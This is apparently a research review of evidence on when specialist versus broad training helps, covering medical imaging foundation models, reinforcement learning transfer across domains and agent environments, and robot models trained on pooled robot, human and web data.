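Specialist models do better with images. Ambsdorf, Munk and colleagues (2025), in *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models*, trained UltraDINO on 2 million fetal ultrasound scans from Denmark. They used the same training method as DINOv2, a general model trained on 142 million ordinary photographs. One test was to sort Spanish scans into six standard views. The researchers first trained only a simple classifier on each model's fixed features, then fine-tuned each whole model.

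| Images used in pretraining | F1 with a simple classifier | F1 after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million fetal scans (UltraDINO) | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| 142 million photographs (DINOv2) | 76.6 | 94.0 |
| 1.3 million photographs (iBOT) | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| 2 million ultrasound scans of many organs (USFM) | 42.8 | 93.9 |
| None | – | 84.8 |

With a simple classifier, UltraDINO scored far higher than DINOv2, which was trained on 71 times as many images. After fine-tuning, the lead almost vanished. Fine-tuning from DINOv2 still gave a score 9 points higher than training from scratch, which is clear evidence that distant data, in this case photographs, can help, although adding more of it did not. The broader ultrasound model scored lowest with a simple classifier, but its training method is known to do badly on such tests.

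Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. With a simple classifier, six medical models detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with AUCs from 0.877 to 0.964, against 0.870 and 0.871 for two general models. Fine-tuning raised the better general model to 0.895. For enlarged hearts, fine-tuning narrowed the gap further, raising the same general model from 0.866 to 0.919, while the medical model that had scored highest fell from 0.945 to 0.937.

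These models differed in size, design and image resolution, and one of the medical models had already been trained on the pneumothorax dataset. The two most similar models are DINOv2 and RAD-DINO, which applies the same method and network to X-rays. RAD-DINO scored 0.915 and DINOv2 scored 0.870, though RAD-DINO also used higher-resolution images. BiomedCLIP, the weakest medical model, was trained on the widest range of medical images, which came from scientific articles.

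High scores for pneumothorax should also be discounted somewhat. A chest tube was visible in 74 per cent of the X-rays with the condition and only 11 per cent of those without, so a model that only detected tubes would score 0.81. Li and colleagues found that the models did use tubes as a shortcut. Tubes don't help with outlining a small pneumothorax, and on that task a network trained from scratch did as well as any of the pretrained ones.

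Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, ran the most controlled of these experiments. He pretrained copies of one small network, each on 100,000 images of a single kind, starting either from scratch or from ImageNet weights. He then fine-tuned every copy on the same chest X-rays. The table gives the average AUC over 14 conditions.

| Images used in pretraining | Starting from ImageNet | Starting from scratch |
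|---|---|---|
| No further images | 0.778 | 0.648 |
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 0.804 | 0.797 |
| Retina scans | 0.773 | 0.774 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.761 | 0.757 |

Only pretraining on chest X-rays gave better results than pretraining on ImageNet. Chest CT scans show the same organs as chest X-rays, but pretraining on them worked slightly worse than pretraining on retina scans, so the benefit apparently depends on how similar the images look. Even so, a network pretrained only on retina scans did far better than one with no pretraining.

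### When specialist data pays

These mixed results may arise because specialist data helps when the general corpus contains little text from the domain, when the model must be small, or when the data is private.

| Comparison | Domain rare in general data? | Small model? | Private data? | Did specialist data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT and its contemporaries | partly | no | partly | yes |
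| English medical models | no | some | no | rarely |
| German medical models | probably | yes | no | yes |
| Lang1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| UltraDINO | yes | yes | yes | yes, until fine-tuning |

The best-supported explanation is that specialist training helps most with text that is rare in general training data. This explains why BloombergGPT's lead was largest on financial filings, and why continued pretraining helped more with German-language medicine than with English.

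A model's small size is not enough to justify training it only on specialist text. Kerner (2024), in *Domain-Specific Pretraining of Language Models*, argues that small models should skip irrelevant text because they can't store everything, which agrees with the theory of limited capacity. His main example is BioMedLM, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained only on biomedical text. It scored 57.3 on a medical exam, compared with 51.0 for GPT-3.5, but only BioMedLM had been fine-tuned for the exam. Jeong and colleagues (2024) tested several medical models, and two of those with 7 billion parameters lost most of their comparisons with general models, while OpenBioLLM-70B lost none. If small size were enough, the smaller models should have gained more from specialist training.

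Privacy matters mainly because private data is missing from general corpora, so it is largely an instance of the first condition. But a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company also has to run its own model, and a small one is cheaper to run. That is a good reason to build a specialist even if a general model would be slightly more accurate.

The explanation also omits that the specialist data must closely match the task. Training on CT scans was no substitute for training on chest X-rays, and training on PubMed articles did not prepare models for hospital notes. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) likewise found that medical models often outperformed general models on the kinds of image they had trained on, while general models were a reasonable choice for rare kinds.

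Labelled examples can make up for missing domain data. When Ambsdorf and colleagues had models outline fetal organs, UltraDINO led DINOv2 by 5.1 points after fine-tuning on 20 images and by 0.3 after 942. Lang1's lead over general models of similar size also shrank with more labelled records, but it persisted even with several hundred thousand.

All the successful language models were trained on both general and specialist text. General text made up about half the training data for BloombergGPT and Lang1, and the German models started as general models. A hospital with unusual records therefore has good reason to add them to a broad corpus, but little reason to train a language model on them alone.

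## Reinforcement learning on few or many kinds of task

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows pretraining and makes a language model's higher-scoring attempts at a task more likely. An *RL environment* consists of the tasks, the actions the model can take and the scoring method. One environment might be a set of competition problems with an answer checker. Another might be a simulated shop where the model has to find and buy the right product.

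Most recent experiments use some version of an algorithm called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt gets an *advantage*:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where *R* is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The correct attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get about −0.6 and become less likely. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore relies on pretraining for at least an occasional success, as the coverage principle suggests.

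### What Amodei and Sutskever disagree about

Amodei expects RL to repeat the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 as developers add more kinds of task. He told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He was a little less sure how far this would go, citing hard-to-check tasks such as planning a mission to Mars and writing a novel. Outsiders can't verify what Anthropic sees internally. Amodei also observed that scores rise steadily with longer training on a wide variety of RL tasks, but this concerns the tasks in training, not new ones.

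Sutskever's doubts start from a puzzling inconsistency in current models. They do very well on hard tests, but when asked to fix a bug, they may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. For comparison, he described two students to Patel. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations on them.

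The comparison gives little evidence about whether broader training helps. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answered only that such people have "it". If "it" is a better way of learning, adding environments won't supply it. But if the second student had learned from a wider range of earlier experience, the comparison would support Amodei's view.

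Patel described two options for developers if a model becomes superhuman at coding contests without developing better judgement about real software. They could add environments that train judgement too, or look for a method that lets a model learn more from one environment and apply it elsewhere. The experiments can show how much a model learns from one environment with current methods and whether adding more environments helps, but they can't show whether the second option is possible.

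### New levels of the same game

The early evidence that RL needs variety comes from video games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can choose how many an agent trains on and test it on new ones. Agents trained on only a few levels tended to memorise them, and it took hundreds or thousands of training levels for agents to do well on new ones.

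*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the approach to 16 games, called Procgen, and varied the layout, artwork and position of objects in each. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels for 256 million frames and still treated an agent with unlimited levels as the gold standard.

All CoinRun levels have the same rules, so the results apply to new levels of a familiar game. They don't show that an agent trained on all 16 Procgen games could play a seventeenth. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish three things a developer can add when training language-model agents, which use tools over many steps. These are more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and environments with different rules.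 They argue that only environments with different rules teach an agent to work out unfamiliar rules for itself. This is a position paper, so the evidence for that claim has to come from experiments.

### Training on one domain

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer between six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but hardly improved at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on them directly. Training on other domains also helped less on harder tests, even in mathematics and code.

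Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixture included the same 3,000 examples from the target domain plus 15,000 from the other five. The added examples evidently did little harm, but this doesn't show that they could have replaced the relevant ones.

Narrowing the selection of problems even within mathematics reduced accuracy on programming. When Cheng and colleagues used mostly hard problems instead of the full range, accuracy was higher on the AIME mathematics contest (21.7 per cent, against 15.8 with the full range) but lower on the HumanEval programming test (73.1 per cent, against 82.3).

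Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on combinations of mathematics, code and puzzles. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests, two coding tests and two puzzle tests. The code score in the last row is calculated from the other averages.

| RL training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
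| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

Mathematics training raised the puzzle score by 13 points and lowered the coding score by 3. Training on all three domains gave the best overall average, though it also used the most examples. Its puzzle score was 12 points lower than with puzzle training alone.

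The result of training on mathematics and puzzles together is the hardest for advocates of breadth to explain. This combination lowered the coding score by 23 points, far more than either domain did alone, so widening the training data made the model much worse at a task the data still left out. Adding code to the mixture reversed the loss, as one would expect if breadth helps mainly by including the kinds of task the model is tested on.

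Better reasoning probably explains only part of the apparent transfer to puzzles. On Zebra, one of the two puzzle tests, the base model scored 0.3 per cent before RL and 18 to 31 per cent after training on mathematics or code. The Instruct version, which had already learned to follow instructions, started at 31.5 per cent and did slightly worse after mathematics training. The base model may therefore have learned mostly to answer in the required format. On the other puzzle test, which asks who is lying and who is telling the truth, both versions improved after mathematics training, so some of the transfer looks real.

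### When a gain is only a change of format

Small changes in the form of a prompt can affect scores more than anything else in these experiments. Li and colleagues trained the Instruct model on truth-teller puzzles and then tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It scored 73.2 per cent with the prompt template used in training and 1.8 per cent with another common template.

The form of an answer can also affect its score. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a base model writes "The correct answer is B)" and its RL-trained successor puts the same letter in a box. A scoring program that accepts only boxed answers counts this as an improvement. When either form was accepted, the score on that set of science questions still rose by 9.8 points, so RL had improved some of the answers as well.

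*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) avoided much of this problem. It trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, but not on the answer formats of the tests used later. The models still improved on four standard reasoning tests, and the improvement came from RL, not the imitation stage before it. Narrow RL can therefore have wider benefits, although these tests were also mostly mathematical.

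### What pretraining had already supplied

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest sign that RL draws on earlier learning. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 examples from one of four domains. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and last training steps.

| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
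|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the four domains raised mathematics scores by 18 to 26 points. Logic training helped almost as much as mathematics training, although puzzles about liars and truth-tellers can't have taught the model much algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and that RL brought it out. By the same reasoning, RL had less to bring out in logic and puzzles because the model had seen little of either in pretraining.

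Other evidence fits this explanation. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which random or even incorrect rewards raised reasoning scores, mainly in Qwen models, although such rewards carry no information about how to solve a problem.

The science gains call for more caution. GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing should score about 25 per cent, but the model started at 8 to 11 per cent, presumably because it often failed to give a readable answer. After mathematics training it scored 19.6 per cent, still below chance, so that gain may come entirely from better formatting.

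Giving a model many attempts at each problem helps to show whether RL taught it new skills or strengthened existing ones. Cheng and colleagues found that on AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model without RL training caught up with the RL-trained one when each had 64 attempts. RL had mostly increased how often the model produced answers it could already produce occasionally. On logic-grid puzzles, however, the RL-trained models solved problems that the models without RL training did not solve even with many attempts. RL can evidently teach new skills too, but in this case it used examples from the same domain.

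Results from one family of models may not apply to another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 with RL on the same mathematics data. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse, so transfer depends on more than the RL data. Adding code to Qwen3's training improved its coding but not everything else. Most of the studies use Qwen models, so their transfer figures are a poor guide to how another company's model would behave.

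### Agents trained in one environment

Mathematics problems and logic puzzles both consist of a question followed by an answer. Agents' environments differ more from one another, because each has its own commands and feedback. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop (a simulated online shop), SearchQA (question answering with a search engine), TextCraft (a crafting game), ALFWorld (household chores in text) and BabyAI (a small grid world). The table shows the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model.

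| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

RL added about 41 points on average in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Transfer was strongest between similar environments. An agent trained on SearchQA gained 18 points in WebShop, because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box.

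The worst failure occurred with agents trained in BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step. The agents learned to rely on the list, and in WebShop, which has no such list, the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

Within one kind of environment, agents can learn a skill that doesn't depend on particular facts. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes search agents trained in a fictional world and tested in newly generated ones that shared no facts with any of their training data. They did about as well in a new world of the same size, and slightly worse in one ten times larger. The rules of searching stayed the same, though, so the new worlds were more like new CoinRun levels than new games.

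*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives a more hopeful answer to Patel's question. After RL on coding tasks, a model improved by 4.7 to 20 points on six benchmarks, four of which came out after the researchers had collected the training data. In a sample of newly solved tasks, the trained model implemented the whole specification, tested its work against the requirements and checked that existing features still worked. The researchers describe what carried over as "a way of finishing work". Such habits could help far beyond coding, but at least some of the benchmarks were coding tests.

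*CoTrace* (2026) reports much weaker transfer. Its agents worked through a *harness*, the software that passes commands and results between a model and a computer. In their usual setting, training helped them solve 10 to 12 more tasks. On a different test of 89 tasks, with a different harness, the RL-trained model solved only about one more than the base model, a difference that could be due to chance. It still beat the base model on another coding test under two harnesses. A developer who trains and tests with the same harness could easily mistake familiarity with the software for a general skill.

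### Adding environments

According to *SPADE* (2026), a growing consensus holds that the next gains for agents will come from more environments rather than better algorithms. The best test of this view keeps the number of problems fixed and spreads them more widely. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, did this in a study with Meta's FAIR laboratory. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 synthetic problems of a single kind, which ask for a program that produces given outputs from given inputs. Another copy got 5,000 of these and 5,000 each of three other kinds:

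- finding an input that would produce a given output;
- predicting a program's output;
- finding an input that makes a test fail.

The copy with mixed training did clearly better at mathematics, which neither copy had trained on. On coding problems, it did slightly worse with one attempt and better with ten. Only the copy trained on one kind of problem overfitted to easy questions.

Sancaktar and colleagues also compared the 20,000 mixed problems with 25,000 real ones from coding contests. The mixed problems again led to higher scores in mathematics, and in coding with ten attempts, for both Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. This comparison is less clean, because the real and synthetic problems also differed in style and difficulty. Adding more real problems did not make up for the lack of variety, as performance levelled off early whether the model trained on 25,000 contest problems or 81,000.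 Sancaktar and colleagues call the number of environments an additional axis for scaling, one of the few published statements on the subject from researchers at a large laboratory.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with 50, 75 and 85 environments, each a simulated set of software tools for work such as booking travel or managing an office. Scores on a test of multi-turn tool use rose with each increase. They report diminishing returns, since the step from 50 to 75 helped more than the step from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain was likely anyway. The smaller sets probably also contained fewer training tasks.

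The number of environments isn't all that matters. With 4-billion-parameter models, Xu and colleagues' 85 environments gave an average score of 30.8 across four benchmarks, while a rival collection of 526 gave 25.5. Much of the benefit seems to come from training on domains similar to those tested. Their environments included travel and commerce, and the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 32 to 44 on airline tasks. Its score fell from 21.9 to 13.2 on telecommunications, which is not among their seven listed domains.

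A larger study tried to measure the value of each kind of variety. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and fitted their results to

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where *L* is the negative logarithm of the success rate, *D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, *L*_∞ is the loss that remains however large *D* gets, and *K* is a constant. A larger exponent α means faster improvement. They distinguish new *worlds*, such as a different code repository or app, from new *structures*, such as different tools within the same world. The last column follows from the exponents.

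| What the developer doubles | Exponent | Cut in avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

The figures for tasks and attempts come from mathematics with a programming tool, and those for worlds and structures come mostly from other domains. He and colleagues claim only that the order is reliable. Environments came ahead of tasks, and tasks ahead of attempts, in all 21 settings they tried. They kept total training almost constant when they varied the number of environments or tasks, so more data can't explain the gains. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement, much as extra data on a few functions failed to help small transformers with new functions.

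This is the strongest evidence that breadth matters in RL, but it covers only new environments of a familiar kind. An agent trained on code repositories was tested on other repositories, not on a different kind of task such as running a household.

### Tests outside every training domain

Fewer experiments test the claim about new tasks. Xi and colleagues trained agents in two environments, one after the other, and tested them in the remaining three. The choice of environments mattered more than having two of them. Training in WebShop and then any other environment raised scores in TextCraft by 10 to 16 points, more than training in WebShop alone. But an agent trained in TextCraft and then BabyAI scored 23.0 in WebShop, down from 38.3 after TextCraft alone.

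Cheng and colleagues also trained larger-scale models, called GURU, on 92,000 examples from all six domains. They compared these with models that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics or science, all starting from the same Qwen2.5 base models. To test unseen domains, they used IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions, and LiveBench, a mixed collection of questions.

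| Test | GURU, 7B | Best narrower model, 7B | GURU, 32B | Best narrower model, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.3 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 89.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.6 | 67.4 | 90.9 | 84.3 |
| Zebra (logic) | 39.4 | 1.0 | 45.2 | 1.2 |
| IFEval (unseen) | 35.8 | 39.6 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| LiveBench (unseen) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 34.3 | 28.8 |

GURU has a large lead in logic because it had trained on such puzzles. On the two unseen tests, IFEval and LiveBench, the smaller GURU was slightly behind the best narrower model. The larger one was level on IFEval and 5.5 points ahead on LiveBench. That might be an early sign that bigger models get more general benefit from varied RL, but it rests on one test, and the models also differed in the amount of training data and the training method.

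Training on a broader set of tasks had a modest advantage in another comparison. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reports that RL on six kinds of short task transferred only weakly to longer and harder tasks. RL on a broad suite of real tasks gave a higher average score across six benchmarks, 31.6 against 27.1. However, scores on two of the benchmarks barely changed, and some of the real tasks may have resembled the benchmarks more than the short tasks did.

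More varied fine-tuning data can also help when it comes before RL. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared models that were fine-tuned on either more varied or less varied worked solutions and then went through the same RL stage. In environments absent from fine-tuning, the more varied solutions raised the share of problems that one model solved within eight attempts by 16.9 percentage points. The RL stage did include those environments, so the result shows that variety helped the model learn from RL, not that the model could solve the problems without relevant training.

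### How far the comparison with pretraining holds

RL resembles pretraining in that repeating similar material brings smaller and smaller gains, while new kinds of material bring larger ones. The plateau with contest problems and the low value of extra attempts are good evidence for this. Amodei is therefore probably right that developers should train on a wider range of environments.

It is less certain that widening the range of RL tasks will produce a sudden general ability, as he thinks wider training data did with GPT-2. One reason is that GPT-1 was trained from scratch on novels, whereas RL starts with a model already trained on much of the web. When RL on logic puzzles improves such a model's mathematics, most of the improvement is due to pretraining. RL on a narrow range of tasks can therefore seem to generalise more than it does, and the model may already have some of the benefits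 of breadth before RL begins.

RL also differs from pretraining in scale. A web corpus contains billions of pages, many of which demonstrate tasks that nobody set out to teach, while the published RL experiments use between a handful and a few hundred environments. Sutskever also pointed out that RL uses a great deal of computing power on each attempt and yields relatively little learning from it. If a jump in generalisation requires as many different tasks as WebText contained, programs will have to generate the environments, because people won't build that many by hand.

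The choice of tasks matters as well. GPT-2's developers tried not to guess which tests their model would face. If Sutskever is right that RL teams take inspiration from public tests, their environments will cover those tests unusually well, and high scores will be weak evidence of how models perform on other work. This could happen because, in the experiments, training usually helped most with closely related tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found the same pattern in robots. Varied scenes helped most with new scenes, and varied objects helped most with new objects.

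None of this rules out Amodei's prediction. The language models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading laboratories train larger models on environments they don't describe in public. Those models may already generalise in ways the smaller ones don't. To show that breadth was the cause, a laboratory would have to vary the number of unrelated environments while keeping the model and the amount of training fixed, then test the resulting models in an environment that nobody had in mind when building the others. If it also enlarges the model and trains for longer as it adds environments, the outcome will be as hard to interpret as the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

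## Robots trained on data from other robots, people and the web

Robotics is a useful test of whether broad training helps outside text, because there is so little robot data. A recording of a robot folding a shirt usually exists only because someone steered the robot through the job, whereas people produce web text without being asked to. Researchers used to train a separate model for each robot and task. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) asked whether robotics could repeat the success of large language and vision models by pooling data. If outside data helps most where relevant data is scarce, as the theory of learning from different domains predicts, robots should benefit more than most systems.

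### Writing movements as text

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction, and produces a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations.

One model can learn from such different material because developers can write a movement as a string of numbers. Google's RT-2, for example, divides each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper moves forward or how wide it opens, into 256 steps. A short movement might be written as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". Predicting the next number in that string is the same kind of problem as predicting the next word of a caption, so the same training method works for both.

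Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model for household robots from the start-up Physical Intelligence. It splits each decision in two:

$$\pi(a, s \mid o, \ell) = \pi(s \mid o, \ell)\;\pi(a \mid o, s)$$

where

- ℓ is the user's instruction, such as "clean the bedroom";
- *o* is the current input from the cameras and joint sensors;
- *s* is the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow";
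- *a* is roughly the next second of movement.

Developers can therefore use captions and human advice to improve how a robot chooses each step, and recordings from other robots to improve how it moves. Robots have different numbers of joints, so the developers fill any unused places in the list of movements with zeros.

### Pooling data from different robots

O'Neill and colleagues collected 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, covering 22 kinds of robot and more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. They retrained two of Google's models on pooled data from nine robot arms and added an X to each model's name. They then ran 3,600 test trials on six robots.

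Pooling data helped laboratories that had little of their own. On five small datasets, RT-1-X succeeded 50 per cent more often on average than the same network trained on one laboratory's data alone. The results were different for robots that already had a large dataset. The table gives success rates.

| Model | Parameters | Robot data | WidowX robot at Stanford | WidowX robot at Berkeley | Google robot |
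|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | one dataset | 40% | 30% | 92% |
| RT-1-X | 35 million | nine robots | 27% | 27% | 73% |
| RT-2-X | 55 billion | nine robots | 50% | 30% | 91% |

The small model got worse with pooled data, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity. Small multilingual models similarly get worse when developers add languages. RT-2-X performed about as well as RT-1 or better, but it is more than 1,500 times larger and also learned from the web, so that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pooling.

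A fairer comparison is between RT-2-X and an RT-2 of the same size whose only robot data came from the Google robot. O'Neill and colleagues tested both models on the Google robot, using skills that were missing from that robot's data but present in the Bridge dataset, which was recorded on a WidowX robot. RT-2 succeeded 27.3 per cent of the time and RT-2-X 75.8 per cent. Without Bridge in its training data, RT-2-X succeeded 42.8 per cent of the time. There was real transfer between robots, but about two-thirds of the gain depended on recordings of another robot performing those skills.

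Pooling made almost no difference with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, where RT-2 scored 62 per cent and RT-2-X 61 per cent. O'Neill and colleagues think web pretraining had already taught RT-2 to handle these. Web pretraining was essential for the skills from Bridge. A 5-billion-parameter version succeeded at them 48.7 per cent of the time with web pretraining and never without it.

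### Tidying unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues wanted a two-armed robot on wheels to tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. They had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in about 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, the web and similar sources.

In the second, narrower stage, the developers dropped the laboratory recordings, kept only successful recordings from homes, and added commands from experts who had talked a robot through its chores. The figure of 97.6 per cent therefore overstates how much of the whole training was far removed from the robot's job. The two stages resemble a language model's pretraining and fine-tuning.

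Researchers tested π0.5 in three real homes and a set of mock rooms. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer or laundry in a basket, or make a bed, and it earned partial credit for each step. It succeeded consistently in the real homes, where many tasks took two to five minutes. All four tasks were in the training data, so the tests measured whether the robot could do them in unfamiliar places.

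Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations to find out how many homes it needed to learn from. Each version trained on the same number of different examples, so the amount of mobile-robot data can't explain the results. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes.

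Two further models trained only on mobile-robot data. Both did much worse, even though one had data from the test homes. This is good evidence for the spillover claim, because data from other robots and the web improved performance even in homes the training data covered. But these two models also had far fewer training examples, so quantity may explain part of the difference.

Black and colleagues also removed one source at a time.

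| Source | What got significantly worse without it |
|---|---|
| Robots fixed in place in many homes | household tasks; picking out the object the user named |
| Many kinds of robot in laboratories | household tasks; picking out the object the user named |
| Web captions, questions and object locations | picking out unfamiliar kinds of object; choosing the next step |
| Commands from experts | choosing the next step |

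The model evidently learned how to handle objects from the robot recordings and how to recognise them from the web data. Removing the web data barely changed the average score on the household tasks, but it made the model much worse at finding objects from categories absent from the robot data, such as a funnel or a pair of safety goggles. Adding recordings from more homes also improved its performance with such objects, though more slowly than with familiar kinds.

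Removing the other robots' data may have done harm partly because it left fewer examples to learn from, since those robots supplied much more data than the mobile ones. This is less likely to explain the harm from removing the expert commands, which made up only about 11 per cent of the mobile robots' examples of choosing a step. A small amount of closely relevant data was again very valuable. GPT-4, which had no training on robot data, was the worst of all the alternatives at choosing steps.

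### Learning from videos of people

People are much easier to record than robots. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot could learn from recordings of people. They had people wear cameras on their heads and wrists, tracked their hands, and treated each person as one more kind of robot. They collected three to five hours of video for each of four tasks.

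Each video included something the robot data lacked. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, while the human video showed people sorting white and brown eggs into separate cartons. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of π0.5 on robot data alone and another on an equal mix of robot data and human video.

| Task | New in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
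| Tidying a spice rack | the kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | the sorting rule | 57% | 78% |

Kareer and colleagues describe this as nearly doubling performance, but that is true only of the two tidying tasks. They ran 20 to 40 trials for each experiment. With 20 trials per model, the dresser result would be 5 successes against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The spice-rack result is much less likely to be due to chance.

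They then repeated the experiment with models that had different amounts of robot pretraining. One had none, only the web training of its underlying model. Others had pretrained on 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the available combinations of scene and task, all from the same types of robot as in the tests. The last had pretrained on the full set plus data from many other robots. Human video didn't help at 0 or 25 per cent, but it clearly helped at 75 and 100 per cent, and it helped even more when pretraining included the other robots' data. For the dresser, human video didn't help at any level up to 50 per cent, and it may have done harm.

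On the egg task, more varied robot pretraining soon stopped improving the model that had no human video, presumably because nothing in the robot data showed which carton a brown egg belonged in. But the same pretraining made the model much better at learning the rule from the video. As Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory would predict, varied experience made the new task easier to learn but did not remove the need for data on it.

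Kareer and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the models' internal features. They plotted the features for human and robot examples in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar examples close together. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot examples formed separate clusters. The clusters overlapped more as pretraining became more varied, which suggests that the models had begun to represent a hand and a gripper in the same way when they did the same job. This explanation fits the results, but t-SNE plots can distort distances, and the researchers did not test whether the overlap caused the improvement.

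The pattern resembles the diversity thresholds in small transformers. However, the more diverse pretraining sets were also larger, so the experiment can't show that diversity alone produced the change.

### π0.7 and tasks with no recordings

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters. Its training data includes human video, web data and recordings of many robots, including failed attempts and attempts by earlier models. Simply adding poor recordings can make a robot imitate them, so the developers labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they use the robot, they ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes.

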